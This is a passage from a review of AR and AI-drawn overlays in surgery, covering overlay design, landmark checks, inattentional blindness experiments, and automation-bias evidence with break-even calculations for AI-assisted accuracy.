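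Ye and colleagues conclude that headsets with overlain graphics are unsuitable for large-scale clinical use. Their geometric argument is convincing, but the averages don't show that the wearer's eyes caused the extra error. The studies differed in their tasks, tracking methods and participants, which Ye and colleagues say rules out a proper statistical analysis. They also write that no commercial headset system lays its graphics over the patient, but their table lists two, xVision and Caduceus S, that use both overlain and adjacent displays. The errors they give for those systems are 1.98 mm and 1.91 mm, not far from the conventional error, although the review doesn't report overlain and adjacent use separately.

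Live recognition removes the need for a scan, but a headset with transparent lenses must still be calibrated for the different positions of the camera and the eye. Without that calibration, a network could outline a nerve perfectly in the camera's picture and the wearer could still see the line beside the nerve. A monitor avoids this problem because the surgeon sees the same picture that the network labels. A headset that shows the patient on video can avoid it too, but the surgeon then has to work from a displaced view. In a test of one orthopaedic system included in Ye and colleagues' review, ten users had a mean error of 4.90 mm with camera video and 4.36 mm with transparent lenses, so video alone did not make them more accurate.

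### Outlines and instruments

*Optimising the Usability of AI Driven Augmented Reality Displays of Critical Structures*, a 2026 study from the UCL group, reports how 38 neurosurgeons used a web-based prototype to rank and comment on overlay designs for pituitary surgery. The anatomy appeared as an outline, a heatmap, a filled mask or a centroid (a single point at the middle of a structure). The overlay could always be visible, appear on request, or respond to the position of an instrument, and it could lie above or below the instrument.

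The surgeons preferred outlines because they were clear, activation by the user because it limited distraction, and placement below the instrument because it gave them a better sense of space. Junior and senior surgeons had similar preferences. The study measured only preferences, and nobody operated, so the rankings can't show which design would lead to safer or more accurate surgery. The paper recommends tests in physical simulations and in patients. *Usability Study of Augmented Reality Visualization Modalities on Localization Accuracy*, a 2026 crossover trial, measures performance directly by comparing how accurately people locate structures in the head and neck with different types of AR display.

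The main reason for using an outline, that it leaves the tissue visible, applies equally to AI. If the sella appears as a circle 12 mm across, a line half a millimetre thick covers about a sixth of the area that a solid fill would. The surgeon can look at the bone inside the line and judge whether it is the sella. The liver surgeons also said that contours helped them judge the alignment when Ramalhinho and colleagues added lines for the liver's front ridge and a ligament on its surface.

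But an outline also emphasizes the edge. With a registered model, poor alignment usually moves the whole edge together, so a surgeon who notices an error on one side can estimate the error on the other. A network's outline, however, can follow the sella closely on the left and extend over an artery on the right. Even human experts, who agreed about the middle of the sella, disagreed about its boundary. The outline rule therefore carries over as a way to keep tissue visible, but surgeons shouldn't treat an AI outline as a cutting line. Although the 38 surgeons preferred outlines, a centroid would be enough to confirm where the middle of the sella is, and it wouldn't suggest a precise boundary.

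The rule of drawing the overlay beneath the instrument also carries over, and AI can help to apply it. A second network can find the tool in each frame so that the software removes that area from the overlay. *How molecular imaging will enable robotic precision surgery* describes excellent results for machine learning in detecting instruments in keyhole video. But if the network misses the tip of a tool, the overlay will cover the part the surgeon most needs to see.

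Live recognition also makes it harder to correct the overlay around a tool. A registered model still contains the anatomy behind the tool, so the lines on either side remain correct after software cuts the tool's shape out of the overlay. A network's outline can bend around the tool, as it did in London, and the same cut would make it look tidier but no more accurate. Software could keep the outline from before the tool arrived, but it would be out of date if the camera or tissue had moved. A gap in the line would at least show the surgeon where the network lacks information.

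### Depth cues and error margins

AR designers have tried many ways to show that a structure lies below the surface, such as adding virtual shadows or mirrors, fading the graphic according to the curve of the surface above it, and using colour to represent depth. Zachmann and colleagues note that researchers have tested most of these techniques only on flat monitors, and that the stereo view in a headset may reduce their advantage. They also describe adjusting the opacity of the live image so that the surface appears to cover the organ beneath it.

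An overlay that marks a visible structure doesn't need depth cues. The sella's outline, for example, belongs on the surface of the bone, where it appears. Structures that the camera can't see are harder. In pituitary surgery, the carotid often shows only as a bulge in the bone, and the London network draws the artery's outline on that bulge, although the artery itself is somewhere beneath it. A CT model includes the thickness of the bone, so software can use it to place a shadow at the right depth. A network that has learned from flat outlines has no measurement of that thickness, so any shadow would rest on an assumed depth, and a convincing 3D artery would be more misleading than a plain line. Depth cues therefore carry over only when the AI system also has a reliable source of depth, such as a registered scan or ultrasound.

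Showing the margin of error carries over even less easily. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a navigation display with coloured ellipses around the instrument tip and the target. Each ellipse, calculated with Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick's method, marks the region that should contain the true position 95% of the time, so the surgeon can see whether the margin is small enough for the task. The calculation covers registration error but not tissue movement, so after an organ shifts, the ellipse can stay the same size and be much too small.

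There is no comparable formula for a network's error. A marker-based system's error depends mainly on how accurately the team locates the markers. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* explains that measurements on artificial models or earlier patients should therefore predict accuracy in later patients. A network's accuracy depends on how the anatomy itself looks, so good results in earlier patients give little reassurance about a patient whose anatomy looks unusual.

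Developers could still measure how far the network's edge lay from the experts' edge in test patients and draw a band wide enough to cover 95% of those distances. Such a band could help with a 2 mm disagreement about where the sella ends, but not when the network had outlined the wrong structure, because the band would surround that structure too. The network's confidence score can't be used to set the band's width without further testing, because that testing is needed to convert a probability into millimetres. The rule is still a good one for AI, but designers need a different way to calculate the margin and must make clear that it covers only errors at the edge.

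### Checking against a known landmark

Surgeons who use registered AR can test it by comparing the overlay with anatomy they recognise. In the epilepsy operations with microscope AR, the display included vessels on the surface of the brain so that the team could check the alignment and update it. If the drawn vessels lay on the real ones, the surgeon had some reason to trust the drawing of a hidden structure nearby.

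This works because the software aligns the model as a whole. For a rigid model, an alignment consists of six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. A mistake in those numbers affects the whole model, so the errors at different points are related. If a landmark lines up exactly but the model is rotated around it by 2 degrees, a structure 20 mm away would be off by about 0.7 mm, and one 100 mm away by about 3.5 mm. A good match at a landmark is therefore strong evidence that nearby structures are aligned, but the evidence weakens with distance.

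Even for registered AR, the check has limits. The landmark shouldn't be one the software used for alignment, because of Fitzpatrick and colleagues' finding about closely fitting markers. A match on a flat screen can also hide an error in depth. If the camera is 60 mm from a 12 mm structure and the model sits 5 mm too deep, the drawing will be less than 1 mm too small. If tissue has stretched between the landmark and the target, the two no longer move together. Surgeons can reduce these problems by checking several landmarks and looking from more than one angle.

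With live recognition, the outlines don't share a single alignment, so one can be right while another is wrong. The network can recognise the broad bulge of the sella and miss the fainter bulge of the artery beside it. Khan and colleagues describe a nearly identical error in their fourth case, where the sella outline was accurate but the carotid outline covered only the centre of the bulge over the artery. Checking the sella first would not have revealed that error to the surgeon.

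The two outlines are partly dependent because they come from the same frame and largely the same network. Blood on the lens may spoil both, and the network can use one structure as context for another. But if the carotid outline is usually poor, confirming the sella outline can't raise confidence in it by much. Suppose the sella outline is right in 90 of 100 frames and the carotid outline in 20. Even if all 20 of those frames are among the 90, a correct sella outline raises the chance that the carotid outline is correct only from 20% to 22%. An obviously wrong sella outline is more informative, since it is a good reason to distrust everything else the network has drawn in that frame.

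This comparison is inferred from how the two kinds of system work. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Ramalhinho and colleagues measured how well a check on one structure predicts accuracy on another. Researchers could measure this fairly easily with labelled video by selecting the frames in which an expert accepts the sella outline and counting how often the carotid outline is also correct. They could then repeat the test with a registered model and compare how quickly the check becomes less predictive as distance from the checked structure increases.

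For now, it is safer to check each AI outline against evidence for that particular structure. For the carotid, this evidence could come from the Doppler probe that the London surgeons already use. Surgeons also need to repeat the check during the operation, because a network's outline can change from one frame to the next, whereas a registered alignment stays valid until the patient, the tissue or the tracking equipment moves.

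Some systems combine the two methods. *Artificial intelligence-assisted spatial correction of augmented reality projections* describes a display for robotic surgery that maps where a radioactive tracer has collected in the body. A segmentation model called SAM2 outlines tissue and follows it through the video, and the software uses the result to keep the map in place as the scene moves. A landmark check regains some of its value here because the map moves as a unit with that tissue. If the outline of the tissue is wrong, the whole map may be in the wrong place, so the surgeon should check the outline first.

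## What operators miss while looking at an overlay

These checks all concern structures that the overlay marks. Even when every line on the screen is accurate, an operator can still miss something the overlay doesn't mark, such as a loose screw or a nerve in an unusual place.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing because attention is on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, in which people watched a video and counted how often the players in white shirts passed a ball. About half of them didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In a study of experts, 20 of 24 radiologists searching CT images for lung nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had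 looked directly at it.

Attentional tunnelling is a wider problem in which an operator focuses on one display, place or task for too long and neglects other things. Sometimes these include things the operator knows about and means to monitor, as when a pilot watches the altitude reading and drifts off course.

The way an overlay helps could also make operators miss things. Without one, a pituitary surgeon has to look over the bone to find the sella and may notice other things on the way. An outline removes most of that search. People also notice things more readily when they resemble what they are looking for. In laboratory experiments cited by Hults and colleagues, people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. A surgeon following a bright line may similarly filter out plain tissue, although this comparison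 is a guess. A solid patch of colour can also hide an unexpected object completely. Missing it then isn't inattentional blindness, because the object is no longer visible, but the consequences for the patient are just as bad.

### Pilots and head-up displays

Aviation researchers encountered this problem decades before surgeons did. A head-up display is a transparent screen that shows flight information over the view through the windscreen, so pilots don't have to look down at their instruments. In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) tested one with eight airline pilots in a 727 simulator, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. The pilots flew 18 approaches with the display and 13 with conventional instruments, and kept closer to the correct flight path with the display.

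But when an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, the pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. With the display, two of the eight never saw the obstacle. At a landing speed of about 70 metres a second, an aircraft travels nearly 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

One early explanation was that head-up displays pull the eye's focus inward, away from the distant scene. But Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001) point out in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology* that researchers had found a similar trade-off on computer displays, where the graphics and the scene were at the same distance. So surgeons who work from a monitor may still have trouble attending to the overlay and the tissue together, even though they avoid the focusing problem of headsets.

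In an experiment by Foyle and colleagues, 32 people flew a simulated aircraft on a monitor, following a winding line of pyramids on the ground while trying to hold an altitude of 100 feet. The altitude appeared as green digits directly over the path in some trials, 7.7 or 15.4 degrees away from it in others, and not at all in the rest. Participants held their altitude better with the digits than without them, wherever the digits appeared. But they followed the path worse when the digits were directly over it than when they were elsewhere.

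The comparison between central digits and no digits was less clear. Its two-sided p-value was 0.08, meaning that if central digits had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur 8% of the time. The experiment is better evidence about where to put information than about whether central digits are worse than none. Participants also knew about both of the tasks it measured, so it demonstrates tunnelling and not inattentional blindness. Foyle and colleagues suggest that people become aware of what they are attending to when they have to move their eyes, but the experiment did not test this.

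On an operating monitor 1.5 metres away, 7.7 degrees is about 20 cm. An altitude reading still makes sense 20 cm from the path, but an outline of the sella has to lie on the sella. A second monitor like the London team's has its own drawback. Léger, Drouin and colleagues (2017) note in *Quantifying attention shifts in augmented reality image-guided neurosurgery* that shifting attention between patient and monitor harms both mental and manual tasks. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared the effects of clutter in the forward view with those of looking away, using helmet-mounted and handheld displays.

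Target cues and AI overlays are often wrong, unlike the altitude digits on a working instrument. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) tested how such errors change the effect of cues on attention. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. Some targets were cued, and the cues were either 100% or 75% reliable. Cues helped participants find expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that people detected unexpected targets more often when the cue shown with them was only partly reliable.

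Participants also relied more on the cues when the terrain was more realistic, provided the cues were reliable. Yeh found no direct effect of realism on trust and attributes the change to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. Surgeons may likewise rely more on an overlay when it marks a structure that is hard to see in live tissue.

These findings suggest that a more accurate overlay won't solve the problem and could make it worse by giving operators less reason to look elsewhere. A review of surgical headsets, *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, likewise warns that AR can distract surgeons from important events even when registration is perfect. It suggests showing the guidance near the surgical view instead of on top of it.

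### Hidden findings in surgical experiments

Case series of surgical patients can't show how often surgeons miss something while looking at an overlay. *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches* cites one series of 15 pituitary patients in which AR received a mean efficacy score of 4.7 out of 5, and another of 165 in which AR was associated with better orientation and no disruption to workflow. Neither result would reveal a missed finding, because surgeons can't report what they didn't notice.

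To test what operators miss, researchers plant an unexpected object and ask people afterwards whether they saw it. Hults and colleagues reviewed four such experiments with augmented reality. In the first, in 2013, Dixon and colleagues had 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steer an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Fifteen saw outlines of structures such as the carotids and optic nerves over the video, and 17 saw the plain video. The participants weren't told that the model also contained a screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. The group with outlines navigated more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either finding, compared with 12 of the 17 who saw the plain video.

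This design could not separate the effect of the overlay from the effect of having navigation information at all. In a second experiment, in 2014, Dixon and colleagues gave the same information to two groups of 25, one seeing it over the video and the other on a second monitor. This time the overlay did not improve navigation. Eight people in the overlay group noticed the screw, compared with 15 in the second-monitor group. Almost nobody in either group noticed the displaced nerve, which may have been less conspicuous than in the first experiment.

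In *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery* (2015), Marcus, Pratt and colleagues recruited 50 medical students and junior doctors with no experience of endoscopy. They used a probe in a model head to find an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The unexpected object was a surgical clip. Ten participants had no guidance. Ten had a triplanar display, which shows three views of a scan on a separate screen. The other 30 had one of three overlays: a solid shape, a wire mesh, or partly transparent contours that appeared on demand.

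Every form of guidance made people faster and shortened the tool's path. But nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip, compared with only two of the ten with the solid overlay and four of the ten in each of the other guided groups.

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Marcus's, also reported an experiment in 2015. They showed 73 surgeons and surgical residents, with an average of eight years' postgraduate experience, a video of an operation with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or no overlay. Some participants counted the movements of two instruments while the rest only watched. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Only 3 of the 39 people who were counting noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were not, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The overlay had no clear effect.

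The table gives the main comparisons for the overlays. The p-values come from applying Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, to the counts that Hults and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Noticed with comparison display | Noticed with overlay | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 (plain video) | 1 of 15 | 0.04 |
| Dixon 2013 | Displaced nerve | 7 of 17 (plain video) | 0 of 15 | 0.008 |
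| Dixon 2014 | Screw | 15 of 25 (second monitor) | 8 of 25 | 0.09 |
| Marcus 2015 | Clip | 9 of 10 (no guidance) | 2 of 10 (solid) | 0.005 |
| Marcus 2015 | Clip | 9 of 10 (no guidance) | 4 of 10 (wire mesh) | 0.06 |
| Hughes-Hallett 2015 | Swab | 7 of 24 (plain video) | 5 of 25 (solid) | 0.52 |

Marcus and colleagues write that the wire mesh and on-demand overlays "mitigated but did not negate inattentional blindness". Their evidence for mitigation is that four of 10 people noticed the clip with each of those overlays, compared with two of 10 with the solid one. If the displays were equally distracting, a gap at least that large would still occur in about 63% of such experiments. Detecting a true difference between 20% and 40% with 80% probability would take about 80 people in each group. The experiment is therefore too small to justify choosing a wire mesh or an outline to help surgeons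 notice more.

The difference between guidance and no guidance is much more convincing. Across the four guided groups, 14 of 40 people noticed the clip, compared with 9 of 10 without guidance (p ≈ 0.003). However, one of the guided groups had no overlay, so the result may be due more to guidance in general than to the overlay.

### Why the experiments disagree

Dixon's and Marcus's participants were steering an instrument, and the guidance showed them where to take it. Hughes-Hallett's participants were watching someone else operate. They didn't need the overlay to watch the video or count instrument movements, so they could have ignored it, and an unused overlay may well have little effect on attention.

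Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suggest instead that AR had made the earlier tasks harder. Dixon's participants had to keep a tracked probe and a reference device in a camera's line of sight while they navigated. Watching a video removed that work, and the effect of AR disappeared. The strong effect of counting supports this explanation, as does Yeh's work on target cues, in which some participants steered through the terrain themselves. According to Yeh, the extra demands of steering affected how people performed when the cues were unreliable.

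Workload probably doesn't fully explain what operators miss. In Dixon's 2014 experiment, both groups had navigation information and so presumably had to manage the tracking equipment, yet fewer people with the overlay noticed the screw. This suggests that placing the information on the working image also makes operators miss more, but with a p-value of 0.09, the comparison can't confirm it.

Speed is another possible explanation. With guidance, Marcus's participants reached the aneurysm sooner and moved the tool along a shorter path, so they may have had the clip in view for less time or from fewer angles. That would still be a drawback of guidance, but surgeons could reduce it by deliberately looking around before they proceed. If guidance instead stops people from noticing a clip that is right in front of them for several seconds, a longer look may not be enough.

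The video experiment found no effect of AR, but it also had limited ability to detect one. Of the 73 participants, 66 noticed the suture in the middle of the picture, so it was too obvious to reveal a difference between the displays. Among the people who were counting, so few noticed the swab that an overlay could hardly have reduced the number. Each overlay group had about 25 people, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect. The swab results are compatible with a solid overlay lowering the noticing rate by roughly 33 percentage points or raising it by 15.

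Differences in experience don't explain the disagreement very well. Marcus tested novices and Dixon tested surgeons and trainees, but both found large differences. In Dixon's experiments, senior surgeons were no better than trainees at noticing the findings, although the groups were too small for a firm comparison. Experience may help people recognise a problem, or it may teach them where they don't need to look, and evidence from elsewhere in medicine is mixed. In one simulation that Hults and colleagues review, 38 of 46 medical students noticed a patient's head moving during an operation, compared with 13 of 31 anaesthetists. In another, 13 of 43 resuscitation experts noticed a disconnected oxygen supply, compared with 11 of 56 people with basic training or none.

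### Was it inattentional blindness?

Hults and colleagues doubt that most medical experiments on inattentional blindness actually measured it. For a clear test, they require an entirely unexpected object, a main task that people can complete without noticing the object, and a direct measure of whether people noticed it. They found 14 relevant medical papers, including the four on AR, and nearly all had faults in design or reporting that left the cause of the missed findings uncertain.

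Three of the four AR experiments used two unexpected objects. Someone who spots a screw may start looking for other oddities, so the second object may no longer be unexpected. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something unexpected. Marcus and colleagues avoided both problems by using only one object, a clip, but they had the smallest groups.

The objection weakens Dixon's 2013 experiment less than it might seem to. Of the 17 people with plain video, seven noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve, but 12 noticed at least one, so only two noticed both. Nobody in the overlay group noticed both. Counting the people who noticed at least one finding is also fair, because the first finding a person sees is unexpected. Having two chances would raise that count, but both groups had the same two chances. The use of two objects therefore can't easily explain why 12 of 17 people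 with plain video noticed at least one, compared with 1 of 15 with the overlay.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Dixon and colleagues asked four, starting with an open question about whether participants had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. In 2013, only 4 of the 32 participants reported anything unusual, so most of the sightings in the table came in answer to more specific questions. Some participants may have said yes to a direct question without having seen the screw, and others may have seen it but not thought it worth mentioning. In the 2014 experiment, 4 of 25 participants with the overlay and 7 of 25 with the second monitor reported something in answer to the open question, a difference that could easily be chance. Hults and colleagues also note that Marcus and colleagues say only that they prompted participants, and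 don't explain how they decided who had noticed the clip.

Many of the failures may have come from divided attention, in which people know that something else might appear and try to watch for it while doing the main task. Missing a damaged nerve harms the patient whether the cause is divided attention or inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something truly unexpected, but the remedies could differ. People's scores on tests of attention and memory predict how well they divide their attention but, according to an analysis of 38 articles that Hults and colleagues cite, do not seem to predict who will notice something truly unexpected. Selecting or training surgeons for good attention might therefore help with divided attention but not with inattentional blindness. For inattentional blindness, Hults and colleagues suggest having another person review the scene with a different goal.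 In an operating theatre, that could be an assistant who watches the picture without the overlay.

### When an AI model draws the overlay

All four surgical experiments used overlays that came from registered scans or that researchers had prepared in advance, and none used live recognition. Hults and colleagues searched the literature in October 2022, so their review would not include any later experiment. In the more recent work on the London pituitary system, neither the patient series nor the study in which 38 neurosurgeons ranked overlay designs used a hidden finding to test what surgeons would miss.

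The basic risk should carry over to AI overlays, since a line on the working area can hold a surgeon's attention whether it came from a CT scan or a neural network. Assuming that AI overlays are free of the problem until someone shows otherwise would be reckless. The effect could be larger or smaller than with the tested overlays, because AI overlays differ from them in several ways.

Yeh and Wickens' results imply that surgeons will keep checking the area around an outline they know is often wrong, while a reliable outline will hold their attention more firmly. In the London system, the sella outline would therefore be more likely to cause tunnelling than the much poorer carotid outline. Findings from one version of a network may also not apply to the next, because retraining could make the outline more accurate and surgeons less likely to notice what lies outside it. In *Fast, Accurate,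 But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied imperfect automated cues in an AR headset, but their participants were searching a scene, not operating.

The London network learned to recognize only a few anatomical structures, so it would treat a screw in the sinus as background, just like healthy tissue. Developers could train a model to detect swabs and screws too, but only objects they have thought of. Surgeons know that a preoperative scan can't show a swab left behind during the operation. With live recognition, they might assume that the network has checked the unmarked areas and found nothing wrong.

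A flickering outline might hold surgeons' attention because changes on a screen are hard to ignore, or it might make them look away from the overlay to check the tissue. Similarly, a false alarm on normal tissue could draw attention away from where the surgeon needs it, or it could send the surgeon to a part of the picture they would otherwise have skipped. None of the four surgical experiments set out to test an overlay that made these kinds of mistakes, so they cannot show which of these effects occur.

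A new test would need to have surgeons operate on a realistic model with a live network, with its normal errors and delay. One group could see the plain video, another the overlay on the main monitor, and a third the same overlay on a second monitor. The model should contain one unexpected finding, and the researchers should decide beforehand which answer counts as noticing it. Eye tracking would show whether people who missed the finding had looked at it, and for how long. Afterwards, participants should look at the scene again with no other task, to confirm that the finding was visible.

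Such an experiment would need many surgeons because each can provide only one result. Once someone has answered a question about a hidden screw, they will look for screws in the next trial. If the overlay has as large an effect as it had on noticing the screw in Dixon's 2013 experiment, about 25 people in each group might be enough. To detect a difference between 20% and 40% in how many surgeons notice the object, three groups would need about 240 surgeons in total. A fourth group using a deliberately less accurate version of the network would take about 80 more, but would show whether surgeons notice less around an overlay as it becomes more dependable.

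## How often operators follow right and wrong overlays

An overlay can also mislead operators about the structure it marks. A surgeon who follows every outline benefits from the right ones but is misled by the wrong ones, while a surgeon who ignores them all gets no benefit from the system. Strong and colleagues classed the findings of 121 of their 140 studies as favourable, but an AI that is usually right can have good average results even if it misleads people nearly every time it is wrong.

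### The break-even point

Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases. The people using it reach the correct answer in a share r of the cases where it is right and a share w of the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then:

assisted accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·w

If the same people would be correct in a share a of cases without the AI, they break even when the two accuracies are equal:

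p·r + (1 − p)·w = a

p·(r − w) = a − w

p = (a − w) / (r − w)

As long as people do better with right advice than with wrong advice, the AI improves their accuracy only if it is right more often than the break-even point. If a is higher than r, that point is above 100%, so even a perfect AI wouldn't help.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured r and w with 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a grade suggested by a simulated AI. In the experiment, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the suggestions were right for the first 10 cases and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. *Responsible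 Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, reports that moderately experienced readers graded 24.8% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they supply r and w but not a. With an assumed unaided accuracy of 70%, the break-even points are:

Inexperienced: (70 − 19.8) / (79.7 − 19.8) = 50.2 / 59.9 ≈ 84%

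Very experienced: (70 − 45.5) / (82.3 − 45.5) = 24.5 / 36.8 ≈ 67%

The simulated AI was right in 70% of the last 40 cases. With an AI that accurate, the inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time, eight points below the assumed 70%, and the very experienced readers about 71% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption, though, and the two groups are unlikely to have the same unaided accuracy.

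| Assumed unaided accuracy | Break-even, inexperienced | Break-even, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 67% | 39% |
| 70% | 84% | 67% |
| 75% | 92% | 80% |

If inexperienced readers scored 60% alone and very experienced readers 75%, the order would reverse. The experienced readers would need the better AI (80% against 67%) because they have less to gain from right advice, even though wrong advice misleads them less.

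The formula also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which isn't true near a carotid artery. If very experienced readers are assumed to be 70% accurate without AI, right advice raises their accuracy by 12.3 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 24.5, so the AI has to be right about twice for every error to break even. If the mistakes it causes are ten times as harmful as the ones it prevents, it has to be right about 20 times for every error, or in about 95% of cases.

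A real AI tends to fail on difficult cases, where people also do badly without it, so the share of its errors that readers repeat can overstate how often it misleads them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and readers gave the same wrong answer in 93 (78%). The unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of those 93 cases, and readers abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12. Across the trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI.

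A low w doesn't by itself prove that the AI did harm. A fair estimate needs operators' unaided accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, which may be far below their overall accuracy if those cases are difficult. Simulated errors partly avoid this problem because researchers can choose where the AI fails, but they may also make it worse by putting failures on easy cases that a real model would have got right.

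### From a graded X-ray to a live picture

A reader can only accept or reject a BI-RADS suggestion, which is a single category, whereas a surgeon can follow one side of an outline, ignore the other, and compare it with the tissue beneath. Wrong outlines should therefore be easier to notice than wrong BI-RADS categories, at least when the structure is visible. It is also harder to define whether an outline is "right", so anyone who applies the formula has to choose a yes-or-no outcome first, such as whether the planned opening stays clear of the artery.

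The effect of time pressure is harder to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites theory that time pressure adds to mental load and makes people rely more on automation. But some of the experiments it cites found more reliance under time pressure, and others found less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Rates from mammography therefore can't be assumed to apply in an operating theatre.

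Live work also changes p, because the operator produces the images that the AI analyses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The share of correct recommendations about whether to take a biopsy was 69.8% before the operators saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to estimate either figure reliably, but the range suggests that operators who get a poor view, and so most need help, also give the AI the worst images to analyse.

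### Outlining the sella with and without AI

Khan and colleagues' 2024 study used still images to test the kind of overlay that was later used during surgery in London. They recruited six participants from each of four groups: medical students, junior trainees, intermediate trainees and experts. Each person outlined the sella on six images. Immediately afterwards, the AI's outline appeared over their own, and they could keep or change their drawing.

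With the AI, the average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%, and participants changed 76 of the 144 outlines. Students gained most, from 66.2% to 78.9%, while experts went from 73.4% to 74.5%. The clearest benefit was that no outlines missed the centre of the sella altogether, compared with eight without the AI, five of them by students.

| Group | Images where Dice improved | Images where Dice worsened |
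|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Experts | 36.1% | 16.7% |

Students' scores therefore improved on three images for every one that got worse, and experts' scores improved on about two for every one that got worse. Students changed only 25 outlines but their scores changed on 32 images, so the counts don't fully match, and small differences between the groups are weak evidence.

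Two limitations make this an early result. The team chose clear frames, with as little blur, blood and mucus as possible, so the AI was probably at its best. Participants also got a second look at each image, and without a comparison group that looked again without AI, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking again. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, in which radiology residents changed 9.7% of their mammogram grades on a second reading with AI.

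The scoring may also have favoured people who copied the AI. With its help, students and junior trainees (80.1%) both scored higher than experts. This is more likely to be because the network had learned from the same group's consensus outlines, which also served as the answer key, than because medical students knew the edge of the sella better than consultants with the same overlay. If so, moving a line towards the AI's version would usually raise the score, even where the true edge is a matter of opinion, and an expert who kept a different but defensible boundary would lose marks.

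These results don't separate good AI outlines from bad ones, which is their most important limitation for measuring reliance. A worsened score could mean that someone followed a bad part of the AI's outline or carelessly redrew a good line.

### Safe zones in gallbladder surgery

When surgeons remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, they most want to avoid cutting the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Several AI systems mark where it is safe to cut. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* points out that these zones follow conventions agreed on by experts and are meant to influence where surgeons look or cut. The review also warns that the AI's output can't rule out a duct that nobody has exposed. A zone can therefore match the experts' drawing exactly and still have a duct hidden beneath it.

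*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* tested an overlay with ten trainee surgeons. Despite five or six years of postgraduate experience, trainees without the overlay were only 64% accurate at identifying the "alert zone" and 62% accurate at identifying the gallbladder's surface. Those with the overlay identified the surface more precisely and chose safer places to start cutting. With unaided accuracy that low, even a fairly unreliable overlay could improve performance on average. But comparing trainees with and without an overlay combines results from good and bad markings, so it can't show what trainees do with bad ones.

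In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran a model called GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations in which the surgeon had injured a bile duct and 11 in which the surgeon hadn't. This can show whether the model would have marked the dangerous area, but not whether the surgeon would have stopped.

A randomised trial has taken GoNoGoNet into live operations. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists 70 participants and a planned date of June 2026 for completing the main measurements. The model colours safe areas green and unsafe areas red on a monitor in the operating theatre, and a second model gives text feedback. A copy of the registration on Syfrah adds that surgeons can ask the research coordinator to switch between the models or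 turn them off. This is sensible for safety but makes reliance harder to measure. A surgeon who notices a wrong zone may have it removed, and unless the researchers record when and why that happens, they will be unable to distinguish a correct rejection from other time spent without AI.

The most direct evidence on real surgical errors comes from video review. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch recordings with or without an AI overlay called EUREKA and note when they thought an injury had occurred. For one video, the overlay group recognised the injury 6.7 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.4 points worse to 20.8 points better. Surgeons without a specialist qualification in keyhole surgery did better with the overlay. Among those with the qualification,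 70.4% recognised the injury with the overlay, compared with 84.6% without it.

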